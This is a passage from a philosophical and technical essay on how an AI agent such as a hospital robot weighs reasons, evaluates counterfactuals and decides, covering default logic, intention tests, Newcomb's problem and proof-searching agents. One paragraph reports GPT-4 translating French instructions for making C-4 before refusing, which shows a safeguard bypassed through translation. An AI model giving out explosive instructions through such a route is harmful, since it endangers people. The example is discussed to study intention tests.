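If U is added, with no priority between the defaults, both are triggered. Relative to {δ₁}, the conclusion O puts δ₂ in conflict, so only δ₁ is binding and the scenario is stable. By the same reasoning, {δ₂} is also stable. Horty describes three ways to proceed. The agent can pick a proper scenario arbitrarily, accept both verdicts and so face a real conflict of obligations, or accept only what every proper scenario supports, which here gives no verdict about the cabinet.

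The hospital presumably intends its rule to outrank a request, so let δ₁ < δ₂. Then δ₂ defeats δ₁, because δ₂ is triggered, is stronger and contradicts δ₁. The scenario {δ₁} is no longer stable, which leaves only {δ₂}, so the robot ought not to open the cabinet. It can still ask the nurse about authorisation or do nothing, and it can use its scores to choose between these two options.

Finally, suppose the patient will die without the drug, and call this fact E. The builder could write the exception in two natural ways. The emergency could be a stronger reason to open the cabinet, with δ₃: E → O and δ₂ < δ₃. Or the emergency could suspend the rule δ₂. Horty adds a predicate Out for this purpose, where Out(δ) means that δ is excluded, and he stipulates that an excluded default cannot be triggered. The exception is then δ₄: E → Out(δ₂).

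| Facts | Defaults | Proper scenarios | Ought the robot to open the cabinet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | δ₁, δ₂ | {δ₁} | Yes |
| N, U | δ₁, δ₂, no priority | {δ₁} and {δ₂} | Unsettled |
| N, U | δ₁ < δ₂ | {δ₂} | No |
| N, U, E | δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₃ | {δ₃} | Yes, because of the emergency |
| N, U, E | δ₁ < δ₂, with δ₄ | {δ₁, δ₄} | Yes, because the nurse asked |
| U, E | δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₃ | {δ₃} | Yes |
| U, E | δ₁ < δ₂, with δ₄ | {δ₄} | No verdict |

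The two versions of the exception give the same result when the nurse has asked for the drug. If nobody has asked, a robot with δ₃ ought to open the cabinet anyway, while a robot with δ₄ no longer has a reason to keep it shut but gains no reason to open it. A hospital whose rule says "except in emergencies" has probably not decided which version it means.

The idea of reasons that exclude other reasons, as δ₄ does, comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised to consider only the son's interests. The decision would undermine public education, which is a reason against the school, but the promise excludes that reason. Several philosophers treat exclusion as reducing a reason's weight to nothing. Horty once did something similar, by letting a default's priority fall below a threshold, but this would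 also exclude every weaker default. He gives a counterexample in which a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The captain's order still applies, although it is weaker than the major's. In the same way, the nurse's request still applies when the emergency excludes the stronger rule.

Horty's definitions also let a weak default exclude a strong one. This should worry a hospital, because the standing rule protects very little if any visitor who shouts "emergency" can trigger an exclusion. Horty tentatively suggests making a rule's conclusion include the claim that the rule itself is not excluded. But on the definitions given here, the scenario in which the exclusion takes effect is still stable, so the robot would have two proper scenarios to choose from. A safer approach is to add to W the fact that nothing excludes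 δ₂ until a doctor has confirmed the emergency.

The theory has other limits. A default can be defeated only by another single default, so requests from ten nurses are no stronger than a request from one. This suits a security rule but not a choice between helping one patient and helping ten. The theory also leaves out probabilities, so the robot cannot take into account a 30% chance of an emergency. Horty lets an agent use defaults to reason about priorities, for instance to conclude that δ₂ outranks δ₁ because standing rules outrank individual requests, but somebody still has to supply those defaults. The logician Richmond Thomason, who reviewed the book admiringly, doubts that anyone has a good theory of how an agent would acquire its defaults, since it is unclear how evidence against a default differs from a mere exception to it.

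### Reason-based choice

Horty's logic is mainly about what the agent ought to do, while *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) is about what the agent prefers. The paper derives preferences, which standard rational choice theory takes as given, from the agent's motivating reasons and a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of reasons.

Each option has certain properties, and at any time some set M of properties motivates the agent. Let M(x) be the properties in M that option x has. The agent prefers x to y if the weighing relation ranks M(x) above M(y). Suppose that entering 417 relieves the patient at once (R) and breaks the standing rule (B), while asking the nurse does neither, and that the robot's weighing relation is

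{R} > ∅ > {R, B} > {B}.

If only R motivates the robot, it compares {R} with ∅ and enters the code. If B also motivates it, it compares {R, B} with ∅ and asks the nurse. The weighing relation is the same in both cases, so the robot has changed its preference without changing how it values anything. A model with only a utility function over the two options would simply replace that function with another.

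In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List distinguish two ways choices can depend on context. The context can affect which properties motivate the agent, as when different descriptions of the same options lead people to choose differently. The motivating properties can also concern the context itself, such as whether an option conforms to a local norm. Properties keep the same role in the theory when they recur in new combinations, so an observer can use the theory to predict choices in unobserved contexts.

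The weighing relation can rank {R, B}, or any larger combination, above or below ∅ for any reason or none. It could therefore reproduce all the verdicts in the table, including those that involve exclusion, but only as entries in a ranking, whereas Horty's theory explains why the emergency changes the verdict. Dietrich and List explain how an agent that knows all the relevant facts can still fail to be moved by one of them, which Horty does not. A designer using their theory has more to write down, since ten properties can form 1,024 combinations. Neither theory specifies which considerations matter.

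### Outcomes for whose sake an agent acts

Observers often have to infer an agent's motivating reasons because nobody has written them down. One approach is to define intention formally and look for outcomes that satisfy the definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

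Suppose the robot is allowed to open the cabinet. Opening it lets the drug reach the patient, which is worth 10 to the robot, and also switches on a light above the door, which is worth nothing. The effort subtracts 1, so opening the cabinet is worth 9 overall. Doing nothing is worth 0.

decision → door open → drug reaches patient → utility
door open → light on

- If the drug were going to reach the patient anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 9. The robot intends the patient to get the drug.
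- If the light were going to come on anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0. The light is a side effect.
- If the door were going to open anyway and the drug to reach the patient as a result, doing nothing would be worth 10. The robot intends the door to open, as a means.

In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The central condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed at the values it has under π].

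Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the condition. This excludes side effects when an agent has several reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity in order to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she also starts to receive.

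Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own causal model, its decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences its utility. The light fails the second condition. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner did not require the decision to influence the outcome. It implied, for example, that a video recommender intended its user to keep the app running by falling asleep, although nothing the recommender did could cause this.

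Ward and colleagues extend the idea to systems whose beliefs and utilities are unknown by testing behaviour instead of comparing utilities. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They used published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained on the normal game kept running to the right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

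They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user medical help. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it more likely refused because the added sentence alerted it to what the text was about. Any guarantee given in words also conveys information, and a change in behaviour may be a response to that information.

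This definition covers only reasons that are outcomes. If the robot leaves the cabinet shut because of the standing rule, the test can detect that reason only if the causal model includes an outcome such as "the rule is kept".

### Agents that act on explicit reasons

Baum and colleagues proposed combining Horty's logic with a reinforcement learner. The learner pursues its task as usual, but a separate module derives obligations from defaults and blocks any action that would violate those obligations. The module learns its defaults from a "moral judge", who tells the agent after a mistake what it should have done and why. This gives at least a practical answer to Thomason's question about where defaults come from.

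In their test case, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge between two shores on a grid. People wander about and may fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot runs into someone on the bridge, it pushes them off. One default requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, and a stronger one requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If someone on the bridge stands between the robot and a drowning person, only the rescue default is binding.

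Baum and colleagues left the evaluation for later, and Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version. She trained one neural network to deliver packages, one to rescue people and one to recognise moves that would push someone off the bridge. A program then played the judge for 100 episodes, and the agent learned both defaults and the priority between them. In 1,000 test episodes,

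- the agent delivered the package every time;
- someone was in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out the rescue in all of them;
- its obligations conflicted in 44 episodes, which was also the number of times it pushed someone off the bridge.

So the agent appears to have pushed people only when its learned priority allowed it. But Dargasz also found that the agent could reason as the judge did and still behave in ways the judge rejected, because the defaults determined which obligations it had while the reward determined what counted as fulfilling them. The judge expected the agent to keep off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid collisions, because the reward penalised nothing else.

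Another test had two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person. An agent trained without the blocking module learned to take that bridge. When the module was switched on, the agent kept trying to step onto the blocked bridge and never delivered a package in 1,000 episodes. After retraining with the module active, it used the other bridge and succeeded every time. A builder therefore can't simply add reasons to a finished learner, because the learner has to find plans that the reasons permit. All these results come from small grids with a few morally relevant facts that the designer had labelled in advance.

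In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe GRACE, the latest version of this design, as a container for almost any AI agent. A moral module uses defaults to work out which types of action are permissible, the contained agent chooses the most effective way to perform one of them, and a guard blocks actions that are not permissible. They argue that most current systems "flatten" moral and practical considerations into one policy, which makes the moral part hard to inspect or contest. Their main example, an illustration rather than an experiment, is a language model that gives therapy and has to balance confidentiality against the risk that a patient will come to harm. They cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, and leave a fuller evaluation to future work.

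### Whose reasons are they?

A critic could say that the robot has no reasons of its own, since the hospital chose the standing rule and a programmer typed it in. A padlock likewise keeps people out of a cabinet for its owner's reasons.

The objection has little force when applied to normative reasons. The fact that a patient will die without the drug counts in favour of opening the cabinet no matter who wrote the program, so the dispute must be about motivating reasons. But the nurse also got her rule from the hospital, and it is still her reason if she leaves the cabinet shut because of it. She differs from the padlock in how she uses the rule. She stops applying it once authorisation arrives, sets it aside in an emergency, and doesn't apply it to the linen cupboard. A robot that runs Horty's logic can do the same. If tests confirm that the reasons it records cause its behaviour, there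 is as good a basis for ascribing reasons to it as there was for ascribing beliefs.

This reply seems right but incomplete, because the nurse can also ask whether the rule is a good one and try to get it changed. Dargasz's agent revises its defaults only when the judge objects, and it can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Its reasons are its own in the sense that it acts on them, but it has not assessed them.

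The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with someone who gives it because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first does it for the right reason. In the bridge example, the rescue network pulls a drowning person out of the water because its training rewarded rescues. The whole system does so because someone is drowning, since that fact triggers the default that puts the rescue network in control. Jahn and colleagues avoid the question by treating such systems as if they were moral agents, without claiming that they are.

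## Working out what would happen under each option

Most of the robot's reasons concern what its actions would bring about. To compare its options, the robot needs sentences of the form "if I did this, that would happen", although it will carry out only one of the actions they mention.

The robot needs counterfactual conditionals, which state what would be true if something false were true. The "if … then" of elementary logic is unsuitable because p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so any conditional with a false if-clause is true. The robot is going to ask the nurse and will not enter 417, so "if the robot enters 417, the patient gets the drug" and "if the robot enters 417, the ward floods" are both true. A planner that searches for proofs of such sentences can reject a good action because it finds one.

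### Three readings that agree

Suppose the keypad has already registered two wrong entries. The robot wants to know what would happen if it entered 123.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis take the question to be about the closest possible world. Stalnaker's version uses the closest-world function from the conditional analysis of ability, while Lewis allows several worlds to be equally close. The closest worlds in which the robot enters 123 have the same code, the same keypad and the same two wrong entries, so the keypad locks.

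Judea Pearl's reading uses a causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

planner → entry → lock
code → lock
earlier wrong entries → lock

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the procedure, which is called an intervention. We delete the arrows that lead into the action, set the action to the value we are interested in, and work out the effects. If the code is 417 and there have been two earlier mistakes, setting the entry to 123 locks the keypad.

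McCarthy and Hayes use the cut for the same purpose. Their example is "If I had struck this match yesterday at this time it would have lit". To test this, we cut the lines where the nerves leave the speaker's head, send the signals for striking a match, and see whether the match lights. That depends on whether it is wet. If we put 1, 2, 3 on the robot's freed output lines, the keypad locks again.

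The three readings agree because they all change the entry and leave the code, the count and the workings of the keypad alone. But judging similarity between worlds takes some care. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024) discusses an example of Frank Jackson's in which Fred stands at the edge of a roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only with a net below him, so he would have lived. Lewis called conditionals like the second onlooker's "backtracking" because they revise the past to explain the change.

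A planner that backtracked would be dangerous. The robot normally opens the cabinet only for authorised staff, so an engineer reading the log might reasonably say, "If it had entered 417, she would have been authorised." If the robot used that sentence to decide, it would conclude that entering the code was harmless. Pearl's intervention rules out backtracking by deleting the arrow from the planner to the entry, and the cut does so by disconnecting the line. On the nearest-world reading, the builder has to rule it out by specifying which similarities count.

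### Learning from a near miss

McCarthy and Hayes wanted their program to learn from mistakes by generating sentences like "had I done thus-and-so I would have been successful". Costello and McCarthy (1999), in *Useful Counterfactuals*, extend this to experiences that the reasoner "did not quite have". Suppose the robot has used up two tries and is about to enter 471 when the nurse stops it and reads out the right code. A program that learns only from failures would learn nothing from this, because nothing went wrong. But if the robot can work out that 471 would have locked the keypad, it has a reason to check with the nurse next time, and it has learned this without any patient missing a drug.

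Costello and McCarthy concentrate on a simple class that they call cartesian counterfactuals. We describe a situation by a list of components that can vary independently, then change one and keep the rest. Here the components could be the entry, the code and the number of earlier mistakes. The actual situation is (417, 417, 2), the near miss is (471, 417, 2), and we use the theory of the keypad to work out the result.

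What would have happened under another option depends on which components we use to describe the situation. Suppose the robot passes a trolley with 5 cm to spare, and we ask what would have happened if it had been 10 cm closer to the trolley's side of the corridor. If the components are the positions of the robot and the trolley, they would have collided. If the components are the robot's position and the gap between the two, the gap stays at 5 cm when we move the robot, so the trolley moves too and there is no collision. Both descriptions of the corridor are correct, but the robot can learn something useful only from the first.

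Costello and McCarthy accept that the truth of a counterfactual depends on a theory, and that different theories are useful in different circumstances. This doesn't make the choice of theory arbitrary. McCarthy had earlier argued that we can defend "he wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees" by showing that the ski instructors' theory fits skiing as a whole. In the open review run by Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, Pearl asked whether the paper's title meant that ordinary counterfactuals were useless, and whether readers would learn from the paper how to identify the useful ones. For a robot, a reasonable test of usefulness is whether changing its behaviour to fit the counterfactual leads to fewer locked keypads.

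### Either the past or the laws

As we saw, if determinism is true, no possible world in which the robot enters 417 has both our past and our laws. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz puts the difficulty in terms of control. The robot controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems it should hold both fixed when it compares its options, but that leaves it with only one option.

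Lewis allowed our laws to be broken. In his nearest worlds, everything matches our world until shortly before the action. Then a small local miracle occurs, such as one extra neuron firing, and afterwards events follow our laws again. The miracle violates our laws but not those of the world where it occurs, and it changes as little as possible. Since almost all of the past stays the same, Lewis's account also avoids backtracking.

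The philosopher Cian Dorr finds this hard to believe. In his example, Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been a miracle, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ. The differences go back through all of history but are microscopic, so the large-scale past stays much the same. The drawback is that what happened long before the robot existed depends, non-causally, on which keys it presses.

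A third group of philosophers wants to keep both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that "the laws would not have been violated" and "the initial conditions would have been the same" both sound true of a choice the agent didn't make. He looks for a semantics that allows both to be true.

The cut is closest to Lewis's answer. It leaves the past as it was and suspends only the rule that fixes the robot's output, which amounts to a small miracle at the output line. A builder can use it without believing that a world with this miracle exists, because the altered system is only a tool for calculation.

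Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* raises a related problem about motives. Someone who is afraid of heights decides to stay away from a cliff edge. If she would not have been afraid had she gone, going may look attractive, since she would have enjoyed the view. If she would still have been afraid, she would presumably have wondered what she was doing there and turned back at once, which is not the outcome she meant to evaluate. The robot has the same problem if the builder changes only one signal, because its normal program might shut the cabinet again a moment later. McCarthy and Hayes's cut avoids this by setting the whole sequence of outputs, but then the robot must not assume that it would carry out the later steps.

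### Newcomb's problem

These details matter when something in the robot's surroundings depends on how the robot decides, which is rarely the case at a keypad. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent is 99% confident that the prediction is right, whichever option it considers. For the robot, the predictor could be an engineer who ran a slightly imperfect copy of the robot's program overnight.

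| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory scores an option by the probabilities of the outcomes conditional on taking that option. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the figures:

- opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
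- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Causal decision theory asks what each option would bring about. The money is either there or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, then

- opaque box only: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

So taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. On the evidential calculation, any accuracy above 50.05% favours taking one box.

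People who take one box tend to leave with more money than people who take both, and they cite this as a reason to take one. A review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* gives the usual causalist reply, that the situation has been arranged to reward irrational people. Causalists also argue that an agent who could see into the opaque box would take both boxes whatever it saw, so it should take both even when it can't see.

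Conditional probability also has problems as a guide to action. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent is damaged, so the action looks bad. Likewise, if the robot would enter 417 only with a corrupted memory, it would count the corruption against entering 417. If it were certain that it would not enter 417, probabilities conditional on entering would be undefined, because the usual formula would divide by zero.

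### Where to put the choice

Pearl's method requires the builder to say which variable in the diagram is the choice. Anna Salamon, whose could/would/should algorithms we discussed at the start, distinguished three possibilities.

The choice can be the action itself, as in ordinary causal decision theory. Setting the action doesn't affect yesterday's prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.

The choice can instead be the physical circuitry between the agent's inputs and outputs. The predictor examined that circuitry, so one arrow runs from the circuitry to the prediction and another to the action. If the circuitry makes the agent take one box, it also leads to that box being full.

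The choice can also be treated as the output of an abstract computation, which both the agent's circuitry and any accurate simulation carry out. Setting that output changes both the action and the prediction, so the agent again takes one box.

The last two differ when there is a copy that nobody has scanned. Suppose the same program controls a robot in another hospital, and the two robots must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. If the choice is placed at the action and the copy cooperates with probability p, the expected score is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting.

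| Place of the choice | Newcomb's problem | An identical program elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Innards | Takes one box | Defects, unless its circuitry physically influences the copy |
| Output of the computation | Takes one box | Cooperates, for 2 instead of 1 |

Each of these placements has problems. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model would contain transistors and no single node for the action. A model without the transistors may miss that some choices take more computation and could overheat the machine. If the choice is placed at the robot's internal circuitry, the agent treats something that was fixed yesterday as something it can set today. That seems to answer the builder's question of which robot to build more than the robot's question of what to do. Many causalists would agree with that answer to the builder's question, since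 they accept that it can be rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the prediction.

If the choice is the computation, the agent has to work out what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different value, though it is logically impossible for the function to have one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory, a successor to this approach, and concedes that fully specifying the theory requires an account of what would follow from such impossibilities.

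Reuben Stern thinks that the dispute between evidential and causal theorists is really about how to represent agency in a causal diagram. Gallow disagrees in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. He says that predictability matters to an evidential theorist, but that a causal theorist takes both boxes whether or not the choice is predictable. Gallow is right about causal theorists who place the choice at the action. But Salamon's diagrams show that someone can keep Pearl's procedure, place the choice elsewhere, and conclude that they should take only one box.

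### Ahmed's bet on the past

Arif Ahmed found a case that doesn't involve a predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of a paper he published in 2014, Suzie must accept one of two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with our actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Suzie is certain of determinism, but she doesn't yet know what she will do.

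| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1 (raise)** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2 (lower)** | +$1 | −$10 |

P is about the distant past, which she cannot affect, so causal decision theory gives it the same probability p under both options:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is. But if she raises her hand, the past did not determine her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. If she follows causal decision theory, she therefore chooses a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

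One reply is that winning Bet 1 and losing Bet 2 are impossible and should not be in the table. Ahmed answers that causal decision theory puts them there, because it considers what would happen if Suzie chose otherwise while the past stayed the same. Another reply is that Suzie's choice causes the past to have been suitable for that choice. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation. Giving up determinism doesn't help much either. If a past state is 20% likely given one act and 80% likely given the other, Ahmed can offer one bet that wins $3 or loses $1 and another that wins $1 or loses $3. The causal theorist takes the first, which loses 20 cents on average, although the second gains 20 cents on average.

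Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, including the causalists, preferred Bet 2. Schwarz is an exception, and in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* he argues that the description of the bet misleads people. If a bookmaker settles the bet by watching Suzie's hand, her payment depends on her hand and not on the past, and causal decision theory agrees that she should lower it. The same goes if P partly concerns what she does now. But if P concerns only the ancient state of the world, it works like a prediction made long ago, and Schwarz thinks she should raise her hand, just as she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

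He finds another of Ahmed's cases much more worrying. An agent is nearly certain that a set of deterministic laws, L, is true, and can win $1 by betting for it or against it. Suppose L is true and the agent bets on it. On Lewis's account, if the agent had bet against L, there would have been a miracle, L would have been false, and the agent would still have won. So betting against L never does worse, and it does better if L is false anyway. Causal decision theory with Lewis's miracles therefore implies that the agent may bet against something it is nearly certain of.

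The readings that agreed in the keypad case disagree here. An intervention or a cut changes the bet but leaves L as it is, so the agent should bet on L. Schwarz suggests a similar solution, but he worries that it describes an inconsistent outcome, in which the past and the laws require one act and the agent performs another. A builder who treats the altered system purely as a device for calculation can accept that. In the bet on the past, however, intervening also leaves P as it is, and Bet 1 still does better.

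### Replies and later theories

James Joyce defended the causal verdict in 2016, using a version of the bet on the past in which the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce argues that if the laws and the past settle the act, the agent has no real choice, so it should evaluate its options on the assumption that they don't, which makes Bet 1 better. Kment raises what seems a strong objection, using a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against determinism costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, an agent that is almost sure of determinism should bet against it to win a dollar.

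Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson instead proposed ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would require breaking the laws. This leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and +$1 for Bet 2, as Ahmed wanted. Causal decision theory was meant to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the revised theory always does. Kment adds a coin toss to the bet on the past, so that each option could win or lose without breaking any law. The revised theory then has no outcomes to ignore, and it picks the wrong bet again. For the bet on the laws, Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* separately proposes either adding impossible worlds to the semantics or changing how the decision is described.

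McNamara keeps the causal rule but makes what stays fixed depend on the context. If the question under discussion is whether L is a law, the answer must be the same in the nearest world as in the actual world. He argues that this gives the intuitive result in both of Ahmed's cases. The relevant question may be obvious to a person from the context, but a robot's builder would have to specify how the robot identifies it.

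Kment's own theory combines evidential and causal decision theory. The agent holds fixed everything its decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws, and evaluates each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with those facts. The theory matches evidential decision theory when the agent is certain that these facts determine its act, matches causal decision theory when it is certain that they don't, and takes a weighted average of the two when it is uncertain. On this theory, Suzie should choose Bet 2, and an agent that is certain of determinism should take one box.

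This makes the values of the options jump suddenly. Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate and an agent initially gives the million a 50% chance of being there. If the agent believes that the past makes one of its two possible acts 99.99% likely, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If it believes that the past completely settles its act, the values become 990,000 and 11,000. Kment accepts the jump, arguing that the probabilities relevant to the decision jump too. The result is still awkward for a robot, because its builder may not know whether the hardware is perfectly deterministic or only very nearly so.

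Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the trouble is more general. Many theories score an option by how good things would be on the supposition that the agent takes it. He claims that no such theory can recommend both betting on well-supported laws and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those same laws. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that his proof assumes the causal theorist starts from the same probabilities in both problems and makes only causal suppositions. She argues that an agent's probabilities can depend on its own decision, and that a causal theorist can use this to avoid the dilemma.

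A hospital can avoid offering its robots bets on the laws of physics, but it will probably run the same program on several of them. If two of these robots meet at the only lift, each may have to decide whether to give way to the other. If each works out what would happen by varying only its own action, it treats the other's move as fixed, even though the two programs will do the same thing when given matching inputs.

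## Deliberating with access to one's own source code

If one of the two robots at the lift could read both programs, it could prove that they will make the same move when given the same inputs. It could then work out what would happen if every robot running the program gave way.

In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The example is fully deterministic. A program called agent() returns a number that stands for an action. A larger program, world(), calls agent() and returns a payoff. agent() has access to the source code of both programs, so it has complete information about itself and its surroundings.

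### A program that reads itself

The agent works in three steps:

1. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the highest U.
3. It returns the A in that theorem.

The proofs could use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do.

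Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, where agent() returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The program world() puts 1,000 in the first box. It puts nothing in the opaque second box if agent() = 2, and 1,000,000 otherwise. It then pays out the second box, plus the first if agent() = 2. Substituting each value of agent() into this code proves "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" and "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000". The search finds both proofs, which use the code of world() but not that of agent(), and the agent therefore returns 1.

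Replacing every call to agent() with a constant and running world() once for each constant would give the same answer with less computation. This applies McCarthy and Hayes's cut to software, and it works if somebody knows every place where the agent's decision enters. The proof search can find those places itself. The agent can even use a prediction from a second program with very different code if it can prove that the two programs return the same number. A program that only compared source code would not detect this equivalence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions one that does not cooperate with a functionally identical partner because the partner's code is formatted differently.

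### Why the other option never looks impossible

If arithmetic is consistent, the search can't find "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000", which would ruin the comparison. We might expect it to, because the agent returns 1, which makes "agent() = 2" arithmetically false, and anything follows from a contradiction.

Suppose the search found a second payoff for action 2, say "agent() = 2 implies world() = 7". Together with the theorem about 1,000, this means that agent() = 2 implies 7 = 1,000, so arithmetic proves that agent() is not 2. A few more lines then prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000". If the length limit leaves room for those lines, action 2 has the highest payoff on the list and the agent returns 2. Arithmetic can verify what any finished program returned, so it would prove both that agent() is 2 and that it is not.

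The agent can't use this argument to discover its own choice, because the argument assumes that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So the agent completes its search without proving that any of its options is impossible. The agent is like Kapitan's hiker, whose choice was contingent relative to the facts he had in mind. The agent has all the facts, but its choice is still open relative to what it can prove from them.

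Slepnev called the result a workable concept of "could", and it seems to show that complete information about oneself need not stop deliberation. He limited the claim to an agent's conditionals about itself. If one agent reasons about another in this way, nothing prevents it from proving what the other will do, and then every conditional about actions the other will not take is provable.

### What the rejected conditionals mean

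In the discussion below the post, one reader asked what we can learn from the theorems about rejected actions. Suppose the search finds "agent() = 1 implies world() = 5" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000". The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000, so both parts of the second theorem are true. But it doesn't follow that the agent would have got 5 if it had returned 1. The reader thought that claim had "no clear meaning" beyond the fact that the search had found a certain theorem.

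The same reader showed that such conditionals can be true and still be a bad guide to action. Suppose that action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and that the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to statements instead of searching for proofs. The module gives 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5", both read as plain "if … then" statements. The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its if-clause is false, so the module was accurate, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have from action 1.

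The agent avoids this in Newcomb's problem because its theorems follow from how world() computes the payoff, whichever action the agent takes. The reply is therefore right that the theorem alone doesn't give "would have" a meaning, though the method still picks the right action in Newcomb's problem. However, some validly proved theorems about rejected actions are just as misleading as the module.

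### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out the standard case, the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

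Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the five. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

□P means "P is provable". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P. An article in Inference explains that this is surprising because, if the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so □P → P is true for every P, yet the system can prove it only when it can also prove P. When P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

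The proof takes five steps.

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Logic allows this kind of self-reference, much as a program can contain a description of its own code.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "L is provable". Hence P is provable.
3. We are given that if P is provable, then P. So P.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L is provable, then P. But that is what L states, so we have proved L.
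5. Since L is provable, P follows by step 4.

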